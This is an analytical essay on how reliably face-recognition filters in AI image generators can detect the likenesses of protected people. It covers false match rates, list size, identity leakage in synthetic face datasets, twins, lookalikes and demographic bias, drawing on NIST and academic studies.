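The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* puts the error rate in NIST's tests at about one in 1,000, depending on conditions. But with kiosk photographs of travellers, the best algorithm missed one true match in 30, and the median algorithm missed more than one in eight. The travellers were cooperating, but nobody was operating the camera, and many faces were tilted down or partly out of the frame. The Federation says accuracy is much lower, and harder to measure, when people are not cooperating and the setting is uncontrolled.

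The choice of algorithm also matters more as the pictures get worse. The median algorithm missed about twice as many true matches as the best one on mugshots, and sixteen times as many when the head was turned. Even a fairly high-ranked algorithm can be much less accurate than the best. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reported in March 2026 that the algorithm in 112th place on border photographs missed 1.08% of true matches, nearly four times the best rate in October. If a company says only that its filter uses face recognition, the filter's accuracy could be anywhere in this range.

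### From photographs to generated pictures

A NIST presentation on biometrics lists a false match rate that is "stable under changes of the data" among the desirable traits of an algorithm. All six tests in the table compare photographs of real people. A likeness filter works with considerably different data, because it compares a photograph with a generated image.

Stylisation is probably the hardest change to deal with. Voters recognise the cartoon minister by his enormous eyebrows because the picture exaggerates what sets him apart. But a network trained only on photographs has had no examples of eyebrows that fill a third of a face, so the same exaggeration may move the cartoon's embedding away from those of the minister's photographs. The detector may also misplace the landmarks or fail to find a face. A filter limited to photorealistic pictures, as Google's may be, largely avoids this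 problem.

Altered age is another difficulty, because an algorithm's success with real ageing gives little indication of how it would score a generated picture of someone at a different age. The mugshot results suggest that a gap of 12 years or more makes almost no difference to the best algorithms, but those photographs showed real ageing in adults. A generator can show a seventy-year-old actor as a boy of eight. The boy's face then depends on what the generator has learned about children in general, and may not look much like the actor did at that age.

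Odd angles and small faces are common in video. The eyes in NIST's mugshots are 113 pixels apart on average, compared with 69 in its visa photographs and 38 in its border photographs. In a generated street scene, they may be only ten pixels apart. A filter can examine many frames and use the clearest one, but each extra frame is another chance for a stranger's face to score above the threshold. In a 2026 study of still images, Borsukiewicz and colleagues found that recognition models disagreed with one another and were prone to errors when faces were distorted, partly hidden or seen from extreme angles.

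Evidence also suggests that realistic generated faces are not so different from photographs. Researchers have trained face-recognition models entirely on synthetic faces and tested them on real ones. In the 2025 review by Borsukiewicz and colleagues, models trained on the two best synthetic datasets, VariFace and VIGFace, reached accuracies of 95.67% and 94.91% on standard tests. A model trained on CASIA-WebFace, a collection of about half a million real photographs, reached 94.70%. Training on synthetic faces would hardly work if they lacked the features that distinguish one real person from another.

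These results are encouraging for a filter that checks realistic portraits, but they have limits. CASIA-WebFace dates from 2014 and is small compared with later collections, which contain tens or hundreds of millions of images. The synthetic datasets were also made specifically for training face recognition, unlike a user's picture of a rock singer as a Renaissance saint.

In their 2026 study, Borsukiewicz and colleagues tested more directly whether generated faces get the same scores as photographs, using nine synthetic datasets and four collections of real photographs. For each real photograph, they ranked its similarity scores with photographs of other people, then checked where its scores with synthetic faces fell in that ranking. If synthetic faces scored like photographs of strangers, their scores would be spread evenly across the ranking.

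Many synthetic faces scored near the bottom, especially against CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. They were less similar to the real people than other real people were, which moved the left of the two hills further left. A threshold set on photographs would then be stricter than necessary and produce fewer false matches per comparison than the operator had planned.

But the shift was uneven. In comparisons against CASIA-WebFace, synthetic faces from generators trained on that collection appeared steadily up to the highest ranks, while those from other generators became scarce near the top. The researchers took this as a sign that the generators had memorised some of their training data. This is a problem for a celebrity filter, because the people on a protected list are those whose photographs a generator is most likely to have trained on. A company therefore can't count on generated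 faces scoring lower against these people than photographs of strangers would.

A company could deal with much of this by using its own generator to make a large number of faces from prompts that name nobody, scoring them against the protected list, and setting its threshold from those scores. It would have to repeat the work whenever it changed the generator or the recognition model, and do it separately for cartoons or video if the filter covered them. It would also have to decide which high scores were mistakes.

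### What the score was trained to answer

A match between two photographs is a mistake if they show different people. The labels in the training data record whether two photographs show the same person, with occasional errors, and both error rates depend on that fact. The network is trained only to determine this.

The man at the bar is generated, so if the filter compares him with the film star, only one of the two images shows a real person. The pair is therefore neither two images of the same person nor images of two different people.

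The makers of synthetic datasets face the same difficulty, because they need several pictures of each invented person. Borsukiewicz and colleagues describe how some of them take a point in a recognition model's embedding space, define it as a new identity and have a generator draw faces to match. Two of these faces show the "same person" because they came from the same point, so a high similarity score between them mainly confirms that the generator matched that point.

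A generated face also usually has no single real person nearby who could stand in for the missing one. When the same researchers found the ten real photographs closest to each synthetic face, those photographs most often showed six to eight different people. In most datasets, one person dominated the ten for fewer than 5% of the synthetic faces. Almost everyone in CASIA-WebFace has at least ten photographs there, so one person could have filled all ten places.

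One reply is that a generated face can count as a stranger's. A filter only has to determine whether the man at the bar is the star, not who he is. This convention is sensible and makes the false match rate meaningful again. However, it also makes every match caused by a chance resemblance an error by definition, even if the resemblance is so close that the star's own fans would think the picture showed him.

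Suppose a company compares a million generated faces with the star's photograph, none of them from prompts that mention or describe him, and 100 score above the threshold. Viewers take 60 of those 100 for the star. If a face counts as his only when it derives from his photographs, and none of the 100 did so through identity leakage, all 100 are false matches. If a face counts as his when viewers recognise him in it, only 40 are. The measured false match rate falls by more than half, although the faces, scores and threshold are the same.

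The false non-match rate also depends on the rule. If a prompt names the star and the generator draws a man nobody would recognise as him, a low score is a false non-match only if the rule counts images derived from him as matches, recognisable or not.

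## Chance matches: why a long list flags almost every face

The examples so far compare a generated face with one photograph. A real filter compares it with everyone on the protected list, and each comparison is another chance of a false match. Even a tiny false match rate can therefore add up to a great many wrongful blocks. (Here, a generated face counts as a stranger's unless it derives from someone on the list.)

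### From one comparison to a whole list

Let f be the false match rate and N the number of people on the list, with one photograph each. The chance that an invented face does not match the first person is 1 − f. If the comparisons are independent, so that the result of one says nothing about the others, the chance that the face matches nobody is (1 − f) multiplied by itself N times. In every other case it matches at least one person, and the chance of that is:

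P = 1 − (1 − f)^N

NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* gives the same formula for searches of face databases and the approximation P ≈ N × f when f is much smaller than 1/N.

One in a million is a fairly demanding value for f. According to *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), NIST uses it in several tests, and Apple claims about the same rate for Face ID, which unlocks its phones. At that rate, the formula gives the following results.

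| People on the list | Expected false matches per face | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1.0% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 5,000,000 | 5 | 99.3% |
| 8 billion | 8,000 | Practically 100% |

If f is one in a million and the list has a million people, the average face has one false match, but some faces have two or three and 37% have none. At the same rate, any invented face matches about 8,000 people on the list in the last row, which is roughly everyone alive. A filter using that list would block every portrait, so it is pointless to ask whether a generated face looks like some real person.

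Suppose a service makes ten million portraits of invented people a day and checks them against a list of 10,000 real people. If each portrait has a 1% chance of matching someone on the list, the filter will wrongly block about 100,000 portraits a day, or more than 36 million a year. If users also make 10,000 pictures a day that do show people on the list, and the filter catches them all, only about one block in eleven will be correct.

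Chance matches are more likely in pictures with several faces. A wedding scene with 20 invented guests requires 200,000 comparisons against the same list, and the chance that at least one guest matches someone on it is 18%.

The company could reduce the false match rate, f, by raising its threshold. But with a million people on the list, f would have to be one in a billion to keep wrongful blocks down to one portrait in 1,000. The company would have to score billions of pairs to verify that rate, and the higher threshold would let through more pictures that do show someone on the list.

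A longer list also tends to contain closer lookalikes. In *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026), Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues searched for the stranger who looked most like each of eight men in a collection of police booking photographs. The closest stranger's average similarity score was 0.181 in a set of 500 photographs, 0.249 in a set of 5,000 and 0.406 in a set of about 24,000.

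They then tested whether people would make the same mistake as the software. In the test, 104 students learned a man's face by sorting photographs, took a short break and looked for him among six faces. When the closest-matching stranger had taken his place, they picked the stranger 8% of the time if he came from the smallest set, 9% if from the middle one and 20% if from the largest.

The students had known each face for only a few minutes, and a film star's fans would presumably do better. All the photographs were of African-American men, so the figures may differ for other groups. Still, people found some of the best matches from a long list convincing, which suggests that these matches are not just quirks of the software.

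Argueta and colleagues note that Michigan police wrongly arrested Robert Williams after a search of 49 million photographs. At a false match rate of one in a million, a search of that size would produce about 49 matches by chance.

### Matches with people the generator never saw

Researchers who study identity leakage have run into the same problem. To check whether a synthetic face dataset reproduces real people from the generator's training data, they usually find the real photograph closest to each synthetic image. If the similarity score between the two is above the threshold, they count the image as leaked.

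Borsukiewicz and colleagues (2026) tested this method on their nine synthetic datasets, most of which had about half a million to a million images. They searched four collections of real photographs: WebFace4M (4.2 million images), CASIA-WebFace (494,000), CelebA (about 200,000) and FFHQ (70,000). They used five recognition models with thresholds set for 0.1% false matches.

In every synthetic dataset, at least 99.9% of the images matched a photograph in CASIA-WebFace, and at least 99.9% matched one in WebFace4M. Five of the nine generators had never used CASIA-WebFace, either for training or to steer the faces they produced, yet their images matched it just as often as the others did. A match alone therefore doesn't show that a generator copied a real person's face. The researchers call apparent leakage from data that a generator never used "phantom leakage".

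The list-size formula predicts this result. At a false match rate of 0.1%, a face compared with 494,000 photographs should have about 494 false matches. Even a collection of 5,000 would flag more than 99% of faces. Real people are flagged too. With the EdgeFace model, the closest stranger to a person in CASIA-WebFace usually scored above the threshold, and was typically closer than the nearest face from CemiFace, one of the synthetic datasets.

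Some of the matches may come from overlap between the collections rather than chance. Researchers built many of these collections by downloading pictures from the web, so the same celebrity can appear in several of them. In their 2025 review, Borsukiewicz and colleagues suggested that such overlaps made some synthetic datasets appear to leak faces from collections their generators had not used. Overlap could explain some unusually close matches, but it could hardly explain matches for nearly every image in five datasets.

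### Where the simple formula fails

The results for CelebA are harder to explain. HyperFace is a synthetic dataset whose generator did train partly on CelebA, so real leakage was possible. The model IResNet18 matched 0.3% of HyperFace images to someone in CelebA, while TransFace matched 57.4% and EdgeFace 97.4%, although all three thresholds were supposed to give the same false match rate. Borsukiewicz and colleagues got 8.8% when they combined the five models.

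With 200,000 photographs and a false match rate of 0.1%, each face should have about 200 false matches, and the formula gives a practically 100% chance of at least one for every model. That prediction is roughly right for EdgeFace and completely wrong for IResNet18. If we still assume independence, the observed shares imply that EdgeFace made about one match in every 55,000 comparisons and IResNet18 about one in every 67 million, both far below the expected one in 1,000.

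The main reason is that f depends on the pictures as well as on the threshold. The researchers had set the thresholds with photographs from a different collection, and synthetic faces tend to score unusually low against CelebA. Other pictures can score unusually high. Grother gives an example in which a face of only 32 by 24 pixels scores high against a stranger's photograph, and shows that false matches become more common as the head turns away from the camera. A filter could therefore falsely match faces in the background of a crowd scene much more often than faces in portraits.

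The rate also varies with who is being compared. Argueta and colleagues point out that doubling the number of men in a database makes searches for men less accurate but hardly affects searches for women. If a protected list consists of 10,000 male footballers, it is a long list for a generated man and a very short one for a generated woman. NIST deals with this by splitting the list into groups. If the list has n₁ people from one group, with a false match rate of f₁ against the face in question, n₂ from another with a rate of f₂, and so on, the expected number of false matches is:

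n₁f₁ + n₂f₂ + …

Independence is a separate assumption, and it can fail even when the average rate is right. Suppose that 1% of generated faces are ordinary-looking enough to match one real person in 10,000, while the other 99% match nobody. The average false match rate is still one in a million. Against a list of a million people, each ordinary-looking face has about 100 matches, so the filter blocks practically all of these faces and none of the rest. That is about 1% of portraits, while the simple formula gives 63%.

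Each face gets one match on average whether or not matches are independent, but independence affects how the matches are spread across faces. The figure of 8,000 matches among eight billion people therefore holds if the average rate is right, while the figure of 63% also requires independence.

Some search software avoids this problem, at least partly. The formula assumes N separate comparisons, and NIST says that most search algorithms work that way but a significant minority don't. Some of that minority adjust their scores to keep the false alarm rate constant as the database grows. Google and OpenAI have not said whether their filters do this, so the table above is a rough guide to how many false alarms a long list can produce, not an estimate for any particular product.

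### Comparing with real strangers

Borsukiewicz and colleagues propose a measure called Scaled Overlap to separate copying from chance. It compares how close synthetic faces are to real people with how close real strangers are to each other, and it does not use a threshold.

They first find the highest similarity score between each synthetic image and any photograph in a real collection. Then they do the same for each real photograph, leaving out other pictures of the same person, so that its closest match is always a stranger. They average the scores from the five models, to reduce the effect of any one model's errors. Scaled Overlap is the chance, expressed as a number from 0 to 100, that a randomly chosen synthetic image is closer to its nearest real photograph than a randomly chosen real photograph is to its nearest stranger. The formula is:

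SO = 100 × ∫ f_S(x) F_R(x) dx

Here f_S(x) is the distribution of the synthetic images' highest scores, and F_R(x) is the share of real photographs whose highest score against a stranger is below x.

Suppose three real photographs have closest-stranger scores of 0.30, 0.40 and 0.50, and two synthetic images have highest scores of 0.35 and 0.45. The first synthetic score is higher than one of the three real scores, and the second is higher than two. The average is one half, so Scaled Overlap is 50, the natural level. If the synthetic scores were 0.45 and 0.55, they would exceed two and three of the real scores, and Scaled Overlap would be about 83.

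This largely removes the effect of list size, because synthetic faces and real people both have closer matches in a bigger collection, and the measure reflects only the difference between them. Against CelebA, HyperFace has a Scaled Overlap of 0.2, which means its faces are much further from the people in CelebA than those people are from one another. EdgeFace had nevertheless matched 97.4% of HyperFace's images to someone in CelebA.

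The researchers also calculated the measure for whole identities by averaging the embeddings of each invented person's many pictures and comparing the averages. Only three of the nine datasets scored above 50 in any comparison. IDNet scored 57.1 and SFace2 scored 68.5 against CASIA-WebFace, and CemiFace scored 93.3 against WebFace4M. In all three cases, the generator had used the collection its dataset was compared with.

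The case against IDNet is much weaker than the case against CemiFace. IDiff-Face, another synthetic dataset, scored 47.6 against WebFace4M even though its generator had not used that collection. IDNet's score of 57.1 is therefore not far above what a dataset can reach without copying from WebFace4M.

In the CemiFace dataset, the researchers traced the problem to the last five of each invented person's 55 pictures, which were copies of a real photograph. The 2025 review had already reported that CemiFace's closest matches were all the same image, but attributed this to a labelling error. When the researchers removed the copies and recalculated, the score for identities fell only slightly, to 89 out of 100, and the score for individual images fell from 53.7 to 49. The remaining pictures were therefore about as close to real photographs as expected by chance, but the people in them were still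 much too close to real people.

CemiFace's identity score was only 44.4 on CASIA-WebFace, the dataset used to train its generator. The real identities came from WebFace4M, which CemiFace's makers had used to tell the generator whose face to draw. A company that checks only its training data for leakage could miss identities that enter this way.

### Earlier evidence of copying

Generators do sometimes copy real people, although phantom leakage casts doubt on one way of measuring leakage. The evidence of copying goes back at least to 2021, and some of it is much stronger than the rest.

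*This Face Does Not Exist... But It Might Be Yours!* (Tinsley, Czajka and Flynn, 2021) tested faces from StyleGAN2, a generator trained on FFHQ. The study used five face recognition models to score the similarity of about 57,000 pairs of a real and a generated face, and about 28,500 pairs of real strangers. With two of the models, the generated faces were closer to the real ones than real strangers were to each other. Two other models showed a slight difference in the opposite direction, and the most accurate model showed no significant difference.

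For one of the two models whose results suggested leakage, false matches were 6.6 times as common between real and generated faces as between different real people. Tinsley and colleagues concluded that people in the training data were 6.6 times as likely to be falsely matched as people outside it. However, every real photograph in the comparison came from the training data, so they had no one outside it to compare with. They also used a setting that pulls generated faces towards the average, which might make those faces more similar to everyone's.

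*This Person (Probably) Exists* (2021) has more direct evidence. It shows generated faces next to photographs from the training data, which included several photographs of each person. Many of the generated faces seem to show the same people in new poses. A generator can therefore reproduce someone's identity without copying any photograph of them, and a search for duplicate pictures would miss the resemblance.

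*Unveiling Synthetic Faces* (Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel, 2024) compared every image in six synthetic datasets with every photograph in a training set used to produce that dataset. Nearly all the synthetic images had a match in the training data at a false match rate of 0.01%. The list-size formula also predicts this result, since even the smaller training set, with 70,000 photographs, would give about seven false matches per face. The study found that passing a threshold is not enough to prove leakage.

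The researchers' case for copying therefore depends on human judgment. They looked through the 1,500 closest pairs for each dataset and published examples in which several observers agreed that the two pictures showed the same person. Some of the synthetic images were only slightly altered versions of the originals, which is hard to explain by chance. The observers also found copies in the DCFace dataset, even though its creators had already removed images that scored as too similar to the training data.

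The other examples, where only the person seems to be the same, are less conclusive. Comparing half a million synthetic images with half a million photographs gives about 250 billion pairs, and the closest 1,500 would probably include some remarkable lookalikes even if the generator had copied nothing. A useful check would have been to show the observers the closest pairs from a collection the generator had never used.

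The clearest evidence concerns whole photographs. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) tested Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator trained on 160 million images. They generated 500 pictures from the caption of each of the 350,000 most duplicated training images, or 175 million pictures in total. A generator normally gives a different picture each time, so they looked for captions that produced at least ten nearly identical pictures.

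"Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models" reports 94 training images that the generator reproduced almost exactly by a strict pixel-by-pixel measure. Inspection by eye brought the total to 109. The main subject was a recognisable person in 58% of these images. A prompt containing only the name of the author Ann Graham Lotz returned a near-copy of her Wikipedia portrait.

This is a small number from 175 million attempts, even though the researchers chose the images most likely to be copied. Most of the images they extracted had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training data. Copying was more common in Imagen, a larger Google generator, which reproduced 23 of the 1,000 images they tried. Both generators are now old, so these rates are weak evidence about current ones.

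The results also leave out many pictures that a likeness rule would cover. When Nasr and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for a photograph of Barack Obama, it produced a clearly recognisable picture of him that was not close to any single training image, so by their definition the generator had not memorised it. The picture still derived from Obama's name and photographs, and a celebrity filter has to catch pictures like this much more often than exact copies.

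### Judging a single picture

A company cannot tell from any of this what to do about the man at the bar. Scaled Overlap describes a whole dataset, so it cannot show whether one image is a copy. Even CemiFace's score of 93.3 does not show which of its generated faces belong to real people.

A low score for a dataset does not rule out a match for any single image in it either. Borsukiewicz and colleagues tested the measure by mixing real photographs into HyperFace, and found that the score rose in proportion to the share of real ones. Suppose a dataset of 500,000 images contains 5,000 exact copies that would score 100 on their own, while the rest would score 10. The overall score would be 10.9, far below the natural level of 50.

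The measure also requires access to the generator's training data, which companies often don't disclose. In *Have I Seen You?*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) used a related method to try to identify the real dataset behind a generator from face-recognition models trained on its synthetic faces. They succeeded in 54.5% of cases, with seven real datasets in the study. This is good evidence that synthetic faces carry traces of their source, but it too concerns whole datasets.

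For individual images, Borsukiewicz and colleagues still recommend comparing scores directly, using several recognition models and having a person check the results. Using several models helps partly because they tend to disagree about people who are not in the collection being searched. In *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching*, Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues (2026) searched for men in a collection of 12,926 booking photographs, one per man, using ten versions of the same model that differed only in their random starting values. When the man was in the collection, all ten versions ranked the same person first in 99.9% of searches. When he was absent, the ten versions together picked more than four different people on average, and all ten agreed in only 5.7% of searches.

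A company could apply this to a protected list by blocking a face only if every model ranks the same celebrity first. Used alone, this rule would still block too many faces. If the results for generated faces matched those for the absent men, it would wrongly block 5.7% of them, compared with the 1% the formula gives for a list of 10,000 with a strict threshold. Requiring both agreement and a high score would block fewer faces than either test alone, but Pangelinan and colleagues used real photographs, so the company would have to test the combination on generated faces. The combination would also miss more true likenesses in poor pictures. When the researchers shrank the search photographs to 14 by 14 pixels, all ten versions agreed in only 28% of searches for men who were in the collection.

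Agreement between models is evidence that the man at the bar looks more like the film star than like anyone else on the list. The models will agree if the resemblance is close enough, regardless of whether the generator learned the star's face from photographs or arrived at it by chance.

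## Lookalikes, and who bears the false alarms

A stricter threshold removes many of the chance matches between strangers, but it is much less effective at removing matches between people who really look alike. If one of them is famous, a filter that blocks that person's face may also block the other's.

### Unrelated doubles

Since 1999, the Canadian artist François Brunelle has been collecting pictures of unrelated people who look strikingly alike. In 2022, a group led by Manel Esteller of the Josep Carreras Leukaemia Research Institute in Barcelona published a study of 32 of his pairs. Brunelle had chosen them by eye, so the group ran the photographs through three face-recognition systems, one academic, one from Microsoft and one from a security company. According to Technology Networks' *Unrelated People Sharing Similar Faces Also Have Similar DNA*, all three systems grouped the two doubles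 together in 16 of the pairs.

The researchers then compared the DNA of those 16 pairs. Nine pairs were genetically similar too, and the variants they shared included some in genes linked to the shape of the eyes, lips and nostrils. This suggests the likeness is partly anatomical, not just an effect of lighting or pose. If so, sharper pictures won't remove it. The doubles scored well above random pairs, but they were less alike than identical twins on two of the three systems, according to Peter Attia MD's *genetic similarities between unrelated look alikes*.

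The sample was small and mostly European, and the photographs were black and white. The study also can't show how common doubles are, because Brunelle had spent years looking for them. But in half the pairs, at least one system failed to group the doubles together, even though an artist had picked them for their resemblance. Whether a filter blocks a star's double may therefore depend on which recognition model the company uses.

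*Reliable Detection of Doppelgängers based on Deep Face Representations* (2022) tested a commercial system on two collections of photographs. The system performed well until the researchers added the lookalike pairs. At thresholds that operators use in practice, a lookalike had a considerable chance of passing as the other person, and the researchers concluded that the system could not reliably tell lookalikes apart. Lookalikes from one collection scored higher than those from the other, so the size of the problem depends on who counts as a lookalike.

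### Twins

Twins avoid that difficulty, because nobody has to judge whether they are alike enough to include. In *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 9a*, Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2022) tested NIST's collection of algorithms on 5,938 images of 698 pairs of twins. Most of the pairs had posed for high-quality portraits at the Twins Days festival. The researchers set each algorithm's threshold to give one false match in 10,000 comparisons between strangers of the same sex. The table gives the results for five of the most accurate algorithms.

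| People compared | False match rate |
|---|---|
| Strangers of the same sex | 0.01% |
| Fraternal twins of different sexes | 2.9% to 16.2% |
| Fraternal twins of the same sex | 78.3% to 84.8% |
| Identical twins | 99.5% to 99.6% |

The few identical twins who were not matched to each other included some with different face shapes and some wearing hats. Even brother-and-sister twins matched at least 290 times as often as strangers did. Siblings who are not twins probably have a similar problem, although NIST left them out of this test. Grother quotes Apple's warning that Face ID is more likely to confuse twins and siblings who look alike.

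A higher threshold would not help much. Identical twins score almost as high as two pictures of the same person, so a threshold that separated them would also reject many true matches. Hanaoka and colleagues found that as algorithms improved on ordinary photographs, they did not get better at telling same-sex twins apart. A few algorithms gave low false match rates for identical twins, but only because they were so inaccurate that they also failed to match two pictures of the same twin.

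The same researchers suggest comparing pores and other skin details, which differ even between identical twins. This needs about 120 pixels between the eyes, and many networks shrink their pictures well below that. It is also unlikely to work on generated images, because a generator usually makes up the skin texture, so the pores in a generated picture of one twin would probably match neither twin's.

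Recent work has not solved the problem. *AHAN* (2026), a paper on verifying identical twins, reports that 3D data and specialised methods can improve accuracy but that no method works fully in all conditions. Progress is also hard to measure. *Revisiting Face Recognition for Monozygotic Twins* (2026) still describes NIST's test as the largest of its kind, and notes that the most widely used collection of twin photographs is over 15 years old and too small to train a modern network.

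Twins are common enough to affect a filter. According to Grother, 0.7% of Americans are identical twins and 2.4% are fraternal twins, and 58% of fraternal pairs are the same sex. A protected list of 10,000 people with those proportions would include about 70 identical twins and 139 same-sex fraternal twins. At the threshold NIST used, about 180 of their twins would match a person on the list, assuming those twins are alive and not on the list themselves.

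### One threshold, unequal errors

People with no famous relative or double can also be unusually likely to be falsely matched, depending on their sex, their age and where they were born. In a 2019 study, NIST tested nearly 200 algorithms on more than 18 million images of more than 8 million people. It found that false matches were more common for women than for men, for East Asians and Africans, and for the oldest and youngest people. False match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10, and sometimes by more than 100, while false non-match rates often differed by a factor of less than 3.

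The gaps are still large. NIST now measures them by comparing good frontal portraits of people of the same sex, age group and region of birth, using a single threshold that gives three false matches in 100,000 comparisons overall. In June 2026, Grother presented the following results for one algorithm, which the company Innovatrics submitted in 2023.

| People compared with others in the same group | False match rate |
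|---|---|
| Polish men aged 20 to 35 | 1 in 16,000 |
| Kenyan women aged 20 or under | 1 in 200 |
| Nigerian women over 65 | 1 in 72 |

The highest rate is about 220 times the lowest. Grother chose the algorithm as an illustration, and others have different patterns. For example, some Chinese algorithms have low false match rates for Chinese faces, so at least part of the gap comes from how developers build and train algorithms. One possible cause NIST mentions is that some groups are underrepresented in the training pictures.

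Suppose a company uses the Innovatrics algorithm at this threshold, and its protected list includes 50 Nigerian women over 65 and 50 Polish men aged 20 to 35. Users then generate invented people from both groups. Counting only matches within a group, and treating comparisons as independent, the chance that the filter blocks a picture is:

Older Nigerian woman: 1 − (71/72)^50 ≈ 50%

Young Polish man: 1 − (15,999/16,000)^50 ≈ 0.3%

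The filter would block half the pictures of older Nigerian women and about one in 320 pictures of young Polish men. These rates come from photographs, so the company would have to test generated faces from each group separately.

A real list might contain far fewer older Nigerian women than young Polish men, which would reduce the difference. With 222 of the men on the list for every one of the women, the filter would block both groups about equally often, but only because it protected so few of the women. If the company made its list fairer by adding Nigerian actresses and politicians, the filter would also block more pictures of invented women who resemble them.

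A group with a high false match rate often gets more false matches than other groups, even when it makes up a small share of the list. In Grother's example, one group makes up a fifth of a list of 100,000 people but has a false match rate 100 times that of the other group. After 1,000 searches for people from each group, the smaller group has about 200 false matches and the larger one has 8.

NIST found a similar pattern in its own search tests. Its researchers set each algorithm's threshold so that about one in 500 searches for Eastern European women who were not in the database returned a false match. At that setting, one algorithm falsely matched one in 16 East Asian women.

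The company could set a higher threshold for the groups with the most false matches. The software would then have to guess each person's sex, age and ethnic origin, and it would miss more true likenesses of the Nigerian women on the list. Grother advises measuring false matches by group, raising the threshold where necessary and avoiding algorithms with large gaps between groups. Choosing a better algorithm seems best, because it doesn't weaken anyone's protection.

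False matches have done serious harm in policing and shops. The Federation of American Scientists counts at least nine wrongful arrests in the United States by March 2026, including Porcha Woodruff's, who was held for 11 hours while eight months pregnant. Staff at the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, which used face recognition to look for shoplifters, searched an 11-year-old girl after a false match. Regulators found that false alarms were more common in stores serving mainly Black and Asian communities, and banned the company from using the technology in its stores for five years.

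A refused picture is trivial compared with an arrest or a search, but people who are arrested or searched at least know it happened and can complain. A user whose pictures of older Nigerian women keep failing may see only a vague error message, and can't compare their results with those of users asking for young Polish men.

### The resemblance depends on the viewer

A company could ask a person to check each match. People are good at recognising faces they know, but their perception of identity in unfamiliar faces is "surprisingly poor" (Blauch, Behrmann and Plaut, 2020, *Computational insights into human perceptual expertise for familiar and unfamiliar face recognition*).

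*Identifiable Images of Bystanders Extracted from Corneal Reflections* tested whether people match faces better in very poor images when they know the person. Researchers extracted tiny images of bystanders from reflections in a photographed person's eyes, then asked viewers whether each image showed the same person as an ordinary photograph. Guessing would give 50% correct answers. The 16 viewers who did not know the faces answered correctly 71% of the time, and the 16 who did know them answered correctly 84% of the time.

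Accuracy in matching faces combines two abilities, accepting true matches and rejecting false ones, and familiarity may not improve both. *Recognizing Disguised Faces* measured them separately in a test with disguised people. Familiarity made participants better at seeing that two pictures showed the same person, but made no significant difference to how often they wrongly said "same person" about two different people. Disguises make the task unusual, so the result may not hold for clear portraits, but it is a reason to doubt that a film star's fans would reliably notice that the man at the bar was someone else.

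Viewers also differ in whom they know. *Avatars with faces of real people* used the faces of 120 real people. The average observer knew about 40 of them, but one knew only 22 and another knew 61. Reviewers who have never seen the star can compare two photographs, but they can't say whether the picture reminds them of him. Trained reviewers also differ in accuracy. Grother cites a study in which forensic examiners and people with exceptional natural ability were equally accurate on average, but individuals within each group varied widely.

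Similarity scores are a poor substitute for people's impressions of lookalikes. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* compared how 177 people and 10 face-recognition networks ranked pairs of faces by similarity. For pairs showing the same person, the average correlation between the people's rankings and the networks' was 0.27, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. For pairs showing different people, the people and the networks disagreed strikingly. A star and her lookalike are different people, so their similarity score is weak evidence of whether people would find them alike.

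Software can beat people at telling lookalikes apart. In *Twin Identification over Viewpoint Change* (2022), Hu, Cavazos and colleagues showed 87 people pairs of images of the same person, of strangers from similar demographic groups, and of identical twins. They gave a network the same task and reported that it did better.

This is surprising, since NIST's algorithms matched nearly all the identical twins to each other. The threshold probably explains the difference. If a network gives twins slightly lower scores than two pictures of one person, a test that compares those scores will show a difference, even when both are far above a threshold meant for strangers. Grother thinks people may still do better than algorithms with twins and siblings if the pictures are good enough, and with people they know well. A twin's mother might do much better than Hu's participants, but a company's reviewers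 won't know most of the people they check.

### The lookalike's claim

Suppose a schoolteacher, Marta, looks so much like a film star that a filter matches their faces. She uploads a photograph of herself to make a birthday invitation in which she is a pirate, and the filter rejects it. Her complaint can be set out as an argument:

1. Marta has an interest in making and using pictures of her own face, as the star does.
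2. That interest does not depend on being famous, or on looking different from everyone else.
3. A filter that relies on the face alone can't block the star's face and allow Marta's.
4. Protecting the star in this way therefore limits what Marta can do with her own face.
5. If a company limits one person in order to protect another, it should make the limit as small as it reasonably can.

So the company should give Marta some way to use her own face, unless every way of doing so would expose the star to serious harm. This doesn't mean the company must stop protecting the star.

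One objection to the first premise is that nobody has a right to an image generator, and Marta can always hire a photographer. This is true, and it makes her loss small when the image is for an invitation. An actress who needed generated test scenes to get work would lose more. In both cases, the company refuses a customer something it offers to others, for a reason unrelated to anything she has done.

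The filter can also protect Marta. If a stranger uploads her photograph to make a sexual picture, the filter will probably reject it because she looks like the star. She might be glad of this protection, though she never asked for it. But she can't give permission for her likeness to be used, as the star could under a system like Sora's cameo.

The third premise is a factual claim, and it is nearly certain for the identical twin of someone on the list. For unrelated doubles, it depends on the recognition model, and a company could reduce the number of people in Marta's position by requiring a match from several models. The premise also applies only to filters that check nothing but the face.

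With a list of 10,000 people and a strict threshold, the filter would put about 1% of users in Marta's position, or a million people if 100 million tried to make pictures of themselves. They are worse off than a user whose invented baker happens to look like an actor, because that user can generate a different baker, while Marta will probably be refused every time she tries to make a picture of herself.

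The star's best objection is to the fifth premise. Strangers try to make fake pictures of her far more often than of Marta, so blocking the face prevents abuse that far outweighs the harm it does. That is a good reason to put the star on the list and leave Marta off it, but not to refuse Marta an exception for her own photographs if the company can make one safely.

Marta's claim to use her own face doesn't extend to passing as someone else. If she poses with a bottle of perfume in an advertisement, viewers may think the star has endorsed it, even though the picture shows only Marta and she agreed to it. Courts have faced this problem in lawsuits over hired lookalikes. The pirate invitation and the perfume advertisement may contain the same face and have the same similarity score, so the filter can't distinguish a fair use of it from an unfair one.

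### Proof of identity, consent records and exemptions

Marta could prove that she exists and is not the star with an identity document and a selfie video, as people do when they enrol with YouTube. But the filter can't distinguish her face from the star's, so the check wouldn't establish that the next photograph she uploads is of her, and she could pass it and then upload pictures of the star.

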